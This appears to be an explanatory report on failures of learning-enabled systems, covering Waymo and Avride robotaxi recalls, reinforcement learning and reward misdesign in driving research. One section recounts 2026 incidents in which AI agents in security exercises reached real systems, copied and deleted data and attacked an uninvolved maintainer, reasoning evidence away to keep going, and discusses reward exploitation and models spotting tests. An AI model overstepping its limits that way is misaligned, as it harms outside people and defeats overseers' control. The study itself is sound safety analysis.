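The incidents continued. Techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, a weak source because it reposts news coverage, mentions one on 1 December 2025 that the district had described to Reuters. The evidence is much better for an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, which investigators reconstructed from video in the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

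At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another vehicle followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

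The November remedy could not have prevented this error if the software accepted the agent's answer, because a rule that puts the school bus first applies only when the software treats the bus's signals as active. In the invented example, even a 1,000-point penalty for passing would not apply once the software accepted a "No". Any guarantee about the car would then depend on the assumption that human agents in Michigan answer accurately.

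Uber had relied on its operator to catch the software's mistakes, but in Austin the car had correctly stopped and a person gave it the wrong information. Because a wrong "no" can put a child in front of a moving car, while a wrong "yes" only makes the car wait some seconds, a more cautious design could require more than one person's answer before the car drives on. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered as they did. The agency is also investigating other incidents in Austin, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

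On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, a procedure for checking whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports, quoting the agency's filing, that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but opening the query does not mean it has found that the remedy failed.

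Journalists have reported several totals for the school-bus incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the figures from schools in Austin and Atlanta. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) has a slightly later figure for Austin.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
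|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations related to the fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Illegal passes in the 2025/26 school year | 19 by 24 November 2025; 20 by early January 2026 |
| Atlanta public schools | Illegal passes | 6 |
| NHTSA | All incidents found in its first investigation | Total confidential; a majority after 17 November 2025 |
| NHTSA | Citations from the Austin district, listed separately in the same filing | 8 |

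These numbers cannot be added together, because one event may appear in several rows. But if NHTSA's confidential total includes the 12 events for which Waymo reported citations, we can roughly infer that more than 12 incidents happened after the fix.

The fix may have prevented most of the incidents it was meant to prevent, even though a majority of the recorded incidents came after it. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, while NHTSA's first investigation stayed open for almost a year afterwards. If NHTSA collected incidents throughout that year, except during eleven weeks of summer holidays, slightly more than half would have come after the fix even if the weekly rate had fallen by three quarters. But the cars are required never to pass such a bus, and they continued to do so.

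Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is consistent with a real improvement, but it's weaker evidence than a lack of incidents would be. A citation requires someone to record the event and pursue it, and the first event of September 2025 led to no citation. Schools were also closed for part of the period since March.

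### Floods, construction zones and the order of priorities

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles of two hardware and software generations.

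The software had already registered the danger, so better detection would not have helped. Its response, slowing down, was wrong for this hazard. Slowing is sensible for a puddle, but above some depth a car loses control at almost any speed, and the only safe response is to stop. Waymo does not explain in its report whether another goal, such as keeping up with traffic, outweighed stopping. Waymo traced the school-bus behaviour to a single release, but the flood recall covers systems produced since March 2022, so the flaw may have existed for years before a car met a flood that exposed it.

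The freeway recall involves competing goals more directly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on 18 May drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an area where crews were working. In an account published by The Washington Times (2026), Elliot Slade, who was riding in one of the Bay Area cars, said the trouble began near a merge.

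Waymo gave two explanations for the Bay Area events and left open whether one or both applied. Either the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone, or it had not recognised the zone. The first problem requires a change in the software's priorities, and the second requires better perception. The June software update addressed both by ranking construction zones higher relative to other hazards and improving recognition of them. It also made the car slow down when it might already be in one. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

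Such an order is hard to get right because a strict rule can sometimes be wrong. Suppose that a lorry ahead sheds its load and the only free space is a closed lane with nobody in it. If the car must never cross a line of cones, it will hit the load. But if avoiding a collision always comes first, the car will drive through the cones whenever the software overestimates a danger in its own lane, even if people are working on the other side. The right choice depends on how likely and how severe each harm is, and the software has to estimate both. School buses are an easier case, since waiting almost never causes serious harm. None of the recall reports reveals whether engineers wrote these priorities by hand or the software learned them in training.

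Five Waymo cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, and seven made it in the Bay Area on another. Because Waymo's cars run the same software, a road layout that confuses one is likely to confuse the next, whereas a second human driver may correctly read a closed ramp that the first misread. A risk estimate that treats the cars' failures as independent will therefore understate the chance of several cars entering the same work site.

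### Restricting where the cars may drive

On the day of the April flood, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. It did not immediately change how the cars respond to water. In May the company called the restrictions an interim remedy and was still developing a final one.

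Waymo also restricted freeway driving after the events in Phoenix, until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the Bay Area events in May. It began installing the new software on 16 June, returned to freeways from 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

In the autumn, Waymo cars again entered closed lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to recall documents cited in Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, a car tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing all traffic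 on Highway 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

California's DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The California restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

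On 19 November Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes, which Rivers reports affects 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. The company reported no collisions or injuries. It had no final remedy yet, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. The problem returned after the June update, so that update did not cover every way of entering a closed lane. It is unclear whether the same fault caused it, because Waymo now attributes the events only to "unusual circumstances".

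On the same day, Waymo filed a recall about junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. An order to stop still applies when a passing lorry hides the officer who gave it, so the software has to track the order as well as the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

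The effect of restricting the domain is easier to predict than the effect of changing the software. A car that never drives on a freeway cannot enter a freeway construction zone, whatever errors its software makes. This requires only that the car can tell freeways from other roads, and a good map is enough for that. The argument is weaker for floods, because weather controls depend on predicting where water will collect, and a sudden storm could flood a road classed as safe. The restriction also applies only to faster roads.

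Such limits restrict what the cars can do but don't improve their driving. Passengers have longer trips, and the cars spend more time on city streets, where they encounter more pedestrians. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at certain hours, which would have prevented many encounters with school buses. Waymo decided that this limit was not worth the drawbacks and relied on its software update instead. That decision looks worse after the later incidents than it did in December 2025.

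### Avride's lane changes

On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which works with Uber, after identifying 16 crashes, many in Dallas and some in Austin. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to slow or stop for vehicles ahead, and struck stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. One crash caused a minor injury. This account comes from The Machine Record, a public register of incidents with automated machines, which summarises the case from NHTSA's records and press coverage.

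All 16 crashes happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Even a monitor who is watching the road may not have time to prevent a crash when a car suddenly changes lanes. NHTSA said the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which are two different problems. An overly assertive system correctly judges the gap between two cars but enters it even when it is too small, whereas an incompetent one misjudges the gap.

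In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their older software might change lanes, merge or veer without giving way or keeping a safe distance. The company planned to update the whole fleet by the end of the month. The description fits the lane-change crashes well, but it does not clearly cover the cars that failed to brake for traffic ahead or hit stationary objects. Avride said that its incidents had become steadily less frequent per mile driven, which may be true but does not show whether the cars yield as they should. The recall summary gives no cause, so the Avride case is much weaker evidence of wrongly ordered priorities than the school-bus recall.

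### A collision without a clear violation in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went around its front and quickly crossed the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car, which was empty, was travelling at 17 mph. It braked and hit her near its right headlight, after she had crossed most of its path from the left.

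The car was traveling at 17 mph when the collision happened, in a 25 mph school zone about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. It covered those 40 feet in roughly 1.6 seconds. The preliminary account does not include the car's speed in the 15 mph zone. NHTSA intends to examine whether it kept to posted limits, so a violation remains possible.

After the impact the car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistance agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb. The Cruise car in San Francisco had started to pull over without waiting for a person to check where the pedestrian was.

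The law is clear about what a car must do near a school bus with flashing lights, and video shows whether the car did it. The main question in the Santa Monica case is less definite. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. A careful human driver might well have gone slower than 17 mph. The law doesn't define appropriate caution with a number, so engineers who want a machine to check for it have to choose one.

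One possible specification is that the car must always be able to stop before it reaches a gap from which a child could run out. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the rate that Uber's engineers treated as hard braking, it needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph. If a child might appear only 3 metres ahead, the car could go no faster than about 9 mph. Applying that limit beside every row of parked or queuing vehicles in a city would make the cars very slow and might cause other drivers to overtake them dangerously. The limit seems reasonable if it applies only near schools at certain hours, but someone would have to decide how near and at which hours. The Santa Monica crash happened just past the point where an existing limit of that kind had ended.

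## How many of these failures involve reinforcement learning?

In the published reports on the vehicle accidents described so far, no investigator or company traces a failure to a component trained by RL. Waymo uses RL to train its driving software but has not disclosed whether the part trained this way caused any of its recalls. The link to RL is firmer for agents built on language models, another kind of learning-enabled system. Developers rely heavily on RL to train these agents, several of which acted against real people and organisations during security tests.

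### Labels, recorded drives and rewards

The main training methods differ in what engineers correct the component against. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer, such as a photograph that a person has labelled "school bus". Imitation learning applies the same idea to driving. The examples are recorded situations, and the "right answer" is whatever the human driver did. The algorithm looks for the policy π with the largest value of

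L(π) = log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + …

Here s₁ is the first recorded situation, a₁ is what the driver did in it, and π(a₁ | s₁) is the probability that the policy takes that action. L(π) doesn't measure what happened afterwards. If 1% of the recorded drivers passed a stopped school bus, a policy that matches the recordings perfectly will also pass one with 1% probability. RL instead maximises J(π), the expected total reward, so it accounts for consequences and needs no examples of good driving. But it depends on the reward function and usually on a simulator.

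A car might pass a school bus illegally because the drivers in its training recordings did so, because the reward for waiting was too low, because a classifier misread the lights, or because someone wrote a bad rule by hand. Each cause has a different remedy: new recordings, a new reward, more labelled images or a corrected rule. An accident is evidence about reinforcement learning only if a part trained that way chose the action, and video of the accident cannot show whether one did.

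The term "end-to-end" describes a system's structure. Engineers can train an end-to-end network by imitation, by RL or by both, so the term doesn't show whether they used RL.

### Uber, Cruise and Tesla

The NTSB described what each part of Uber's software did, but not how Uber had trained it. The software combined data from lidar (laser sensors), radar and cameras, and gave priority to some sensors over others and to newer detections over older ones. In the Tempe crash, the first label for the woman came from radar and all the later ones came from lidar.

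Sorting objects into vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles is a typical use of supervised learning, so the unstable labels probably came from a learned classifier. The path predictions and the one-second delay before braking followed rules that engineers had chosen. Uber may have used RL elsewhere in the software, but nothing in the sequence of events suggests that it did.

In the Cruise accident, the relevant learned component was the model that predicted the woman's movements before the first impact. Engineers can train a model like this without RL, by comparing its predictions with recordings of where pedestrians went a few seconds later. The published investigations don't include Cruise's training method. The decision to pull over afterwards was programmed, so it isn't evidence about any training method.

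Tesla's cars depend more heavily on learning. Axios lists Tesla with the start-ups Wayve and Waabi among the companies developing end-to-end networks. The accounts of Tesla's crashes don't describe how Tesla trained the software in the cars involved, and Tesla changed that software many times over the decade the crashes cover. In the Katy crash, the driver was overriding the software, so even full details of its training would explain little.

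### How Waymo trains its driver

On 9 December 2025, the day before it submitted its school-bus recall report, Waymo published the most detailed account of its training. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) linked the publication to recent deadly incidents involving pets. A Waymo spokesperson denied that the account was a response to bad press and said the company wanted to show AI specialists how its technology differed from competitors'.

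The shared foundation model has two parts that take in information. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and which interprets images and text together to make sense of rare scenes. For example, this model can prompt the car to turn around if a vehicle is burning beside an otherwise clear lane. Both parts feed a third, which predicts what other road users will do, produces maps and generates possible trajectories for the car.

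Waymo adapts this model into three large "teacher" models: a driver, a simulator and a critic. The teachers are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so engineers train smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, a process called distillation. The car is driven by a student that only approximates its teacher, so a guarantee about the teacher would not automatically apply to the car.

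Waymo uses RL in what it calls the inner learning loop. The driver model acts in simulated traffic, the simulator computes what happens next, and the critic evaluates the driving. The driver receives rewards or penalties for its actions, and RL uses them to update it. In Markov decision process terms, the simulator stands in for the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), and the critic helps to supply the reward R(s, a). Both depend on learned models that can be wrong, whereas in a textbook example both are known exactly.

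Waymo also runs an outer loop, in which the critic flags poor behaviour in recordings of real driverless trips and Waymo generates better alternatives to serve as training data. It then tests the improved driver in the simulator, where the critic checks the correction. Waymo says it releases the new driver only after its safety process has confirmed "the absence of unreasonable risk". It doesn't specify whether the driver learns from the corrected examples by imitation, RL or both.

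Based on this account, RL probably shaped the behaviour of the recalled cars, but neither the account nor the recall reports connect RL to any particular fault. The school-bus fault began with a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Like Cruise's pedestrian model, such a predictor can learn from recordings of what people did next. The new predictions exposed a wrong order of priorities, which might have come from the RL reward, from recorded driving or from a hand-written rule.

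The flood recall could have a similar range of explanations. If Waymo's simulator did not represent a car losing control in deep water, for example, the driving software could have learned that slowing down was enough, because it would never have been penalised for continuing. That would be an RL failure in the sense used here. But a hand-written rule to slow down when water is detected would have produced the same behaviour. Waymo has not published enough to tell these explanations apart.

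Waymo's onboard validation layer did not stop the illegal manoeuvres, whichever component proposed them. The recalls are therefore evidence that the checks around a learned driver can fail, even if RL had nothing to do with the original error.

### Robots and aircraft trained mainly by RL

Machines that learn their movements mostly through RL are a more direct test. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues showed in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) that a four-legged robot could run and get up after a fall using controllers trained in simulation. Many legged and humanoid robots now learn to walk this way. There are few detailed public records of these robots injuring people.

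The incidents that did become public are thinly documented. In a video that circulated in 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid robot hanging from a frame thrashed violently while people backed away. Its operators blamed a whole-body control policy that they had started while the robot's feet were off the ground. If the policy was trained only with the robot's feet on the ground, its training did not cover this situation. Developers usually train such policies by RL, but the operators' short explanation is weak evidence of how this one was trained.

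In a lawsuit filed the same year, Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. The company rejected the allegations. Even if true, they do not show whether the fault was in a learned controller, a motor or ordinary code.

Drone racing provides better numbers. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced an RL-trained drone called Swift against three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races. Of the ten it lost, four ended in a collision with the opponent and four in a collision with a gate. Swift therefore lost almost a third of its races to crashes. A drone can still be a champion with that record because racing rewards speed and tolerates crashes, but the same record would be unacceptable for a vehicle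 near people.

There have been demonstrations of RL agents flying fighter aircraft, but so far no documented accidents. In 2020 an RL agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, partly with head-on gun attacks that US Air Force training rules forbid because they risk a collision. DARPA and the Air Force later let AI agents, some of them trained by RL, fly a modified F-16 called the X-62A against a crewed F-16. The safety pilots on board did not have to switch off the AI during those dogfights. This is encouraging, but the flights were few and closely supervised.

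The small number of recorded injuries is only weak evidence that RL-trained machines are safe. Most of them work behind nets, on tethers or far from the public, and nobody publishes the total hours they spend near people. US employers must report severe workplace injuries, but when a robot hurts someone, they don't have to say how its controller was trained. Robotaxis look worse in the public record partly because regulators require their operators to report crashes.

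### Language-model agents in the 2026 incidents

A language-model agent is a program in which a model that generates text also issues commands to a computer, reads the results and continues until it finishes a task. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, then use RL to improve how it answers questions and carries out tasks. In RL terms, the state is the text so far, including the results of earlier commands, and an action is the next piece of text or the next command. The reward may come from human preferences, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

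In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records. It eventually widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

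Claude Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems and gained access to a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with a name similar to that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped after concluding that the accounts were real. When Anthropic reran that incident from earlier points, the model usually continued, so its stopping may have been luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was involved in the fourth incident, which Anthropic had not yet studied as closely.

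Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often treated the internet as simulated. It later withdrew that interpretation and found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. For example, when Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from that model's incident, the copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic called the incidents serious, but found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempts by the models to conceal their actions.

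In a separate incident, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gives models internet access and disables some safety filters to measure their full abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. In the most severe run, it tried to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that the incident caused no real-world harm.

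Like Uber's crash, these incidents involved failures of supervision. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the companies' incidents and AISI's involved different failures, but nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. Isolating the models from the internet would have prevented the outside effects, whatever they tried to do.

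AISI then tested how much the behaviour depended on what the model had been told (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers resumed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the attack, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 samples.

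This result fits fairly well with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An explicit instruction stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples, but a failure rate of about one in eight is high for an instruction not to attack someone.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final, harmful step against an outside party in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two never did. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Later Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that their alignment was being tested, so the improvement may be smaller in real use.

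### Did RL teach the models to behave this way?

RL could in principle produce biased reasoning. In a simple form of RL, after each run the algorithm changes the network's weights, written θ, in proportion to

(G − b) · [ ∇ log π(a₀ | s₀) + ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … ]

G is the total reward of the run, b is the average reward of comparable runs, and each ∇ term is the direction in which to change the weights to make one of the run's actions more likely. If a run earns more than average, every action in it becomes more likely, including any bad reasoning.

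Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. In half of its runs it explains away a warning and carries on, and it finishes the task 60% of the time. In the other half it stops to investigate, and it finishes 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.4, so the reward minus this baseline (G − b) averages +0.2 in the runs where it explains the warning away and −0.2 in the others. Nobody intended to reward explaining warnings away, but training will make it more common, which is one way an agent can exploit its reward.

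If this mechanism is at work, biased reasoning should become more frequent during an RL run, which developers can check. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from RL training, but the rate did not rise during training. Anthropic concluded that its training tasks probably did not reward biased reasoning directly, and it could not identify a single root cause.

That finding counts against the simplest explanation but does not rule out RL. A model could learn persistence from thousands of tasks in which persistence was harmless, then apply it where a careful person would stop. This could happen even if biased reasoning did not become more common on the training tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but they describe their evidence as "relatively indirect" because they had little information about how the developers had trained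 the models.

They do have evidence that the cause wasn't just a lack of ability. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have let the model continue. If the model had simply been bad at judging evidence, some of its invalid justifications should have supported the conclusion that the target was real. Mythos 5 also gave more of these justifications than less capable Anthropic models did.

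Anthropic also found that adding more alignment tasks (tasks designed to train acceptable behaviour) to RL reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. This is more informative than comparing finished models, because Anthropic changed part of the training and measured the effect. It shows that RL can influence the behaviour, but not that RL created it. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to run the same scenarios on copies of one model before and after RL, and on copies trained with different rewards.

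AISI found a similar pattern when it studied cheating on its security tests. Every model sometimes cheated, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more often. AISI inferred that the details of training substantially affect cheating. But training includes text prediction, imitation of good answers and several kinds of RL, so this result does not isolate the effect of RL either.

### Which accidents bear on RL

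The cases differ both in how much the learned part mattered and in how well anyone has documented its training:

| Case | Learned part involved | Evidence that RL trained it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Probably the object classifier | None published |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Prediction of the woman's movement before the first impact | None published |
| Tesla, Katy | Driving software, which the driver was overriding | None published |
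| Waymo recalls | Probably the driver model, including its predictions | Waymo uses RL to train the driver, but has not linked RL to the faults |
| Avride recall | Unknown | None published |
| Language-model agents, 2026 | The model that chose every action | RL is a large part of training, but its role in the behaviour is unproven |

The Tempe and San Francisco crashes are evidence about learned components in general and the hand-written rules around them. They give no reason to think RL is more dangerous than other methods.

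Waymo's recalls come closest to RL among the road cases, because several involve a car that detected a hazard and then chose the wrong action, and RL trains a policy to choose actions. But hand-written rules can also put priorities in the wrong order, so these errors favour the RL explanation only if RL makes them more likely. To settle the matter, Waymo would have to identify the component that made the car drive on and explain how it trained that component.

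The language-model incidents are the best evidence about agents that have been through extensive RL. They show that such an agent can break a limit while pursuing its task, even if it can state that limit correctly when asked, so testing whether an agent knows a rule cannot replace testing whether it follows the rule during a long task. A robotaxi developer cannot use the 60% failure rate as an estimate for a car, however, because the scenarios put models under pressure to solve very difficult security problems.

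## Why does earning a high reward not mean meeting the requirement?

RL training represents a requirement such as "never pass a stopped school bus with flashing lights" only as points gained or lost, so an agent driving a car will break the requirement whenever it expects to earn more points by doing so. Raising the penalty helps, but the rewards and penalties together have to produce the right choice in every situation the car meets. Even with the right rewards and penalties, an agent can learn a habit that earns full reward in training but fails on the road.

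### The school bus in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designers subtract 1 point for every second of delay. A car behind a stopped school bus expects to wait 30 seconds, which costs 30 points. Driving around the bus costs 2 points. A collision costs a further C points, and p is the probability that passing causes one. The expected cost of passing is 2 + p × C, so the agent passes whenever

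p < 28 / C

With C = 10,000, it passes whenever the risk is below 1 in 357. A car that took a 1 in 357 risk once a day would collide about once a year.

The designers could raise C. For the agent to wait when the risk is only 1 in 100,000, C must exceed 2.8 million. But C also applies to the rest of the drive. Suppose a trip earns 100 points and carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a collision of any kind, including a scraped bumper. The expected penalty is then more than 280 points, so the agent does not make the trip. Separate penalties for hitting a child and scraping a bumper would reduce this problem, but the designers would then have to set each one correctly, and the agent would have to estimate each risk.

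A more direct remedy is to penalise passing itself, whether or not anyone gets hurt. With an extra penalty of 100 points, the agent waits out the 30 seconds even if it sees no danger. But it still passes if it expects to wait more than 102 seconds, perhaps because the bus driver is helping a child in a wheelchair. It also passes if it thinks there is only a 20% chance that the lights are flashing, because the expected loss from passing is then 22 points. A penalty of a million points would prevent both errors, but it would also keep the car waiting behind a parked bus whenever the agent saw a 1 in 10,000 chance that the lights were flashing.

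The agent also has to learn the effect of the penalty from experience. If passing causes a collision once in 100,000 times, the agent must pass about 100,000 times, on average, to have one collision. Each time it passes without a collision, it scores 28 points more than it would by waiting. A simulator can supply that many runs, but the agent will learn the right risk only if simulated children step into the road as often as real ones do.

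### Published rewards for driving

Researchers have often set these penalties far too low. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied RL to driving. They included every such paper they found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues for automated driving. They arbitrarily chose ten for closer study and asked those papers' authors for missing details. They then applied eight checks to the reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

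| Check | What to look for | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving rather than for an outcome | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, none of it shown to be safe in the 8 studied closely |
| Preference order | A worse drive that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Indifference point | More tolerance of risk than people would accept | All 9 rewards |
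| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | A racing agent that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that the reward leaves out | Example: passenger comfort |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms that count the same outcome | Example: collisions and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
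| Incomplete description | Missing details of the task or reward | 9 of 10 papers |

"Shaping" means adding hints that speed up learning, such as a penalty for changing lanes. These hints can also encourage unsafe behavior. For example, a car penalized for every lane change may learn to stay close to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably rather than change lanes.

Knox and colleagues tested whether rewards rank outcomes as people do by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. People would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards the researchers could test gave the crash a higher total. One was published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. The researchers estimated that a car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route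 earned 501 points, while a parked car earned none.

The other two rewards ranked the parked car higher, so the question was how much risk they would accept. Knox and colleagues looked for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

For a 2018 reward function for crossing junctions, Knox and colleagues estimated a total reward of −1 for staying parked, 0.8 for a successful crossing and −10.1 for a crash. Driving and staying parked therefore have the same expected reward when 83.5% of crossings succeed, or about five safe crossings for every crash. Since each crossing was only about 20 metres long, driving had the higher expected reward as long as the car covered at least 0.11 km per collision. Under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, the threshold was 1.02 km per collision. A car that only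 just met that threshold would crash about 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate.

These estimates depend on assumptions about route lengths and speeds, and one of the nine tasks was a racing game, where crashing matters less. But the gap is so large that moderate errors would not change the conclusion. The study is weaker evidence about commercial robotaxis, because the ten rewards come from research papers published between 2017 and 2020.

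Low crash penalties have a practical purpose. An agent that receives a large penalty for every crash early in training may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues accept this, but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent's driving improves.

They also suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent C. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $30 an hour (an invented figure), waiting 30 seconds costs 25 cents, and the car should pass only if the risk of killing someone is below about 1 in 46 million. That limit is far stricter than the one implied by the published rewards, but it still allows the car to pass when the risk is low enough, whereas the law forbids passing however small the risk.

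### What later driving rewards changed

Some later designs respond to this criticism. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, describe an agent that drives into an obstacle because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision. They removed the penalty for running out of time and added one for getting dangerously close to other vehicles, so the agent loses points before it hits anything.

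Abouelazm and colleagues tested the agents at simulated junctions without traffic lights. The new risk term cut the share of drives ending in a collision from 35.5% to 19.6% in the lightest traffic and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the densest. But the share of drives that left the road rose from 0.2% to 7.3% in light traffic and from zero to 12.8% in dense traffic. The researchers still set the size of the penalty for collisions and leaving the road by trial and error.

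*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward than an older design that gave points for driving close to a target speed. At a red light the target speed was zero, so a stationary car earned full marks until the light changed. Lights in the simulator stayed red for long periods and green for short ones, and some agents learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red.

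The new reward for each step is the percentage of the route completed in that step, reduced by factors for minor faults such as speeding. A serious fault, such as a collision, ends the drive. Because a whole route is worth only 100 points, an agent can't collect points forever by waiting. The new agent, which was also trained on far more data, reached a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for the older design. A hand-written planner that had extra information about the test scenarios scored 73. *CLEAR* (2026) has since used the same form of reward to train an end-to-end driving model.

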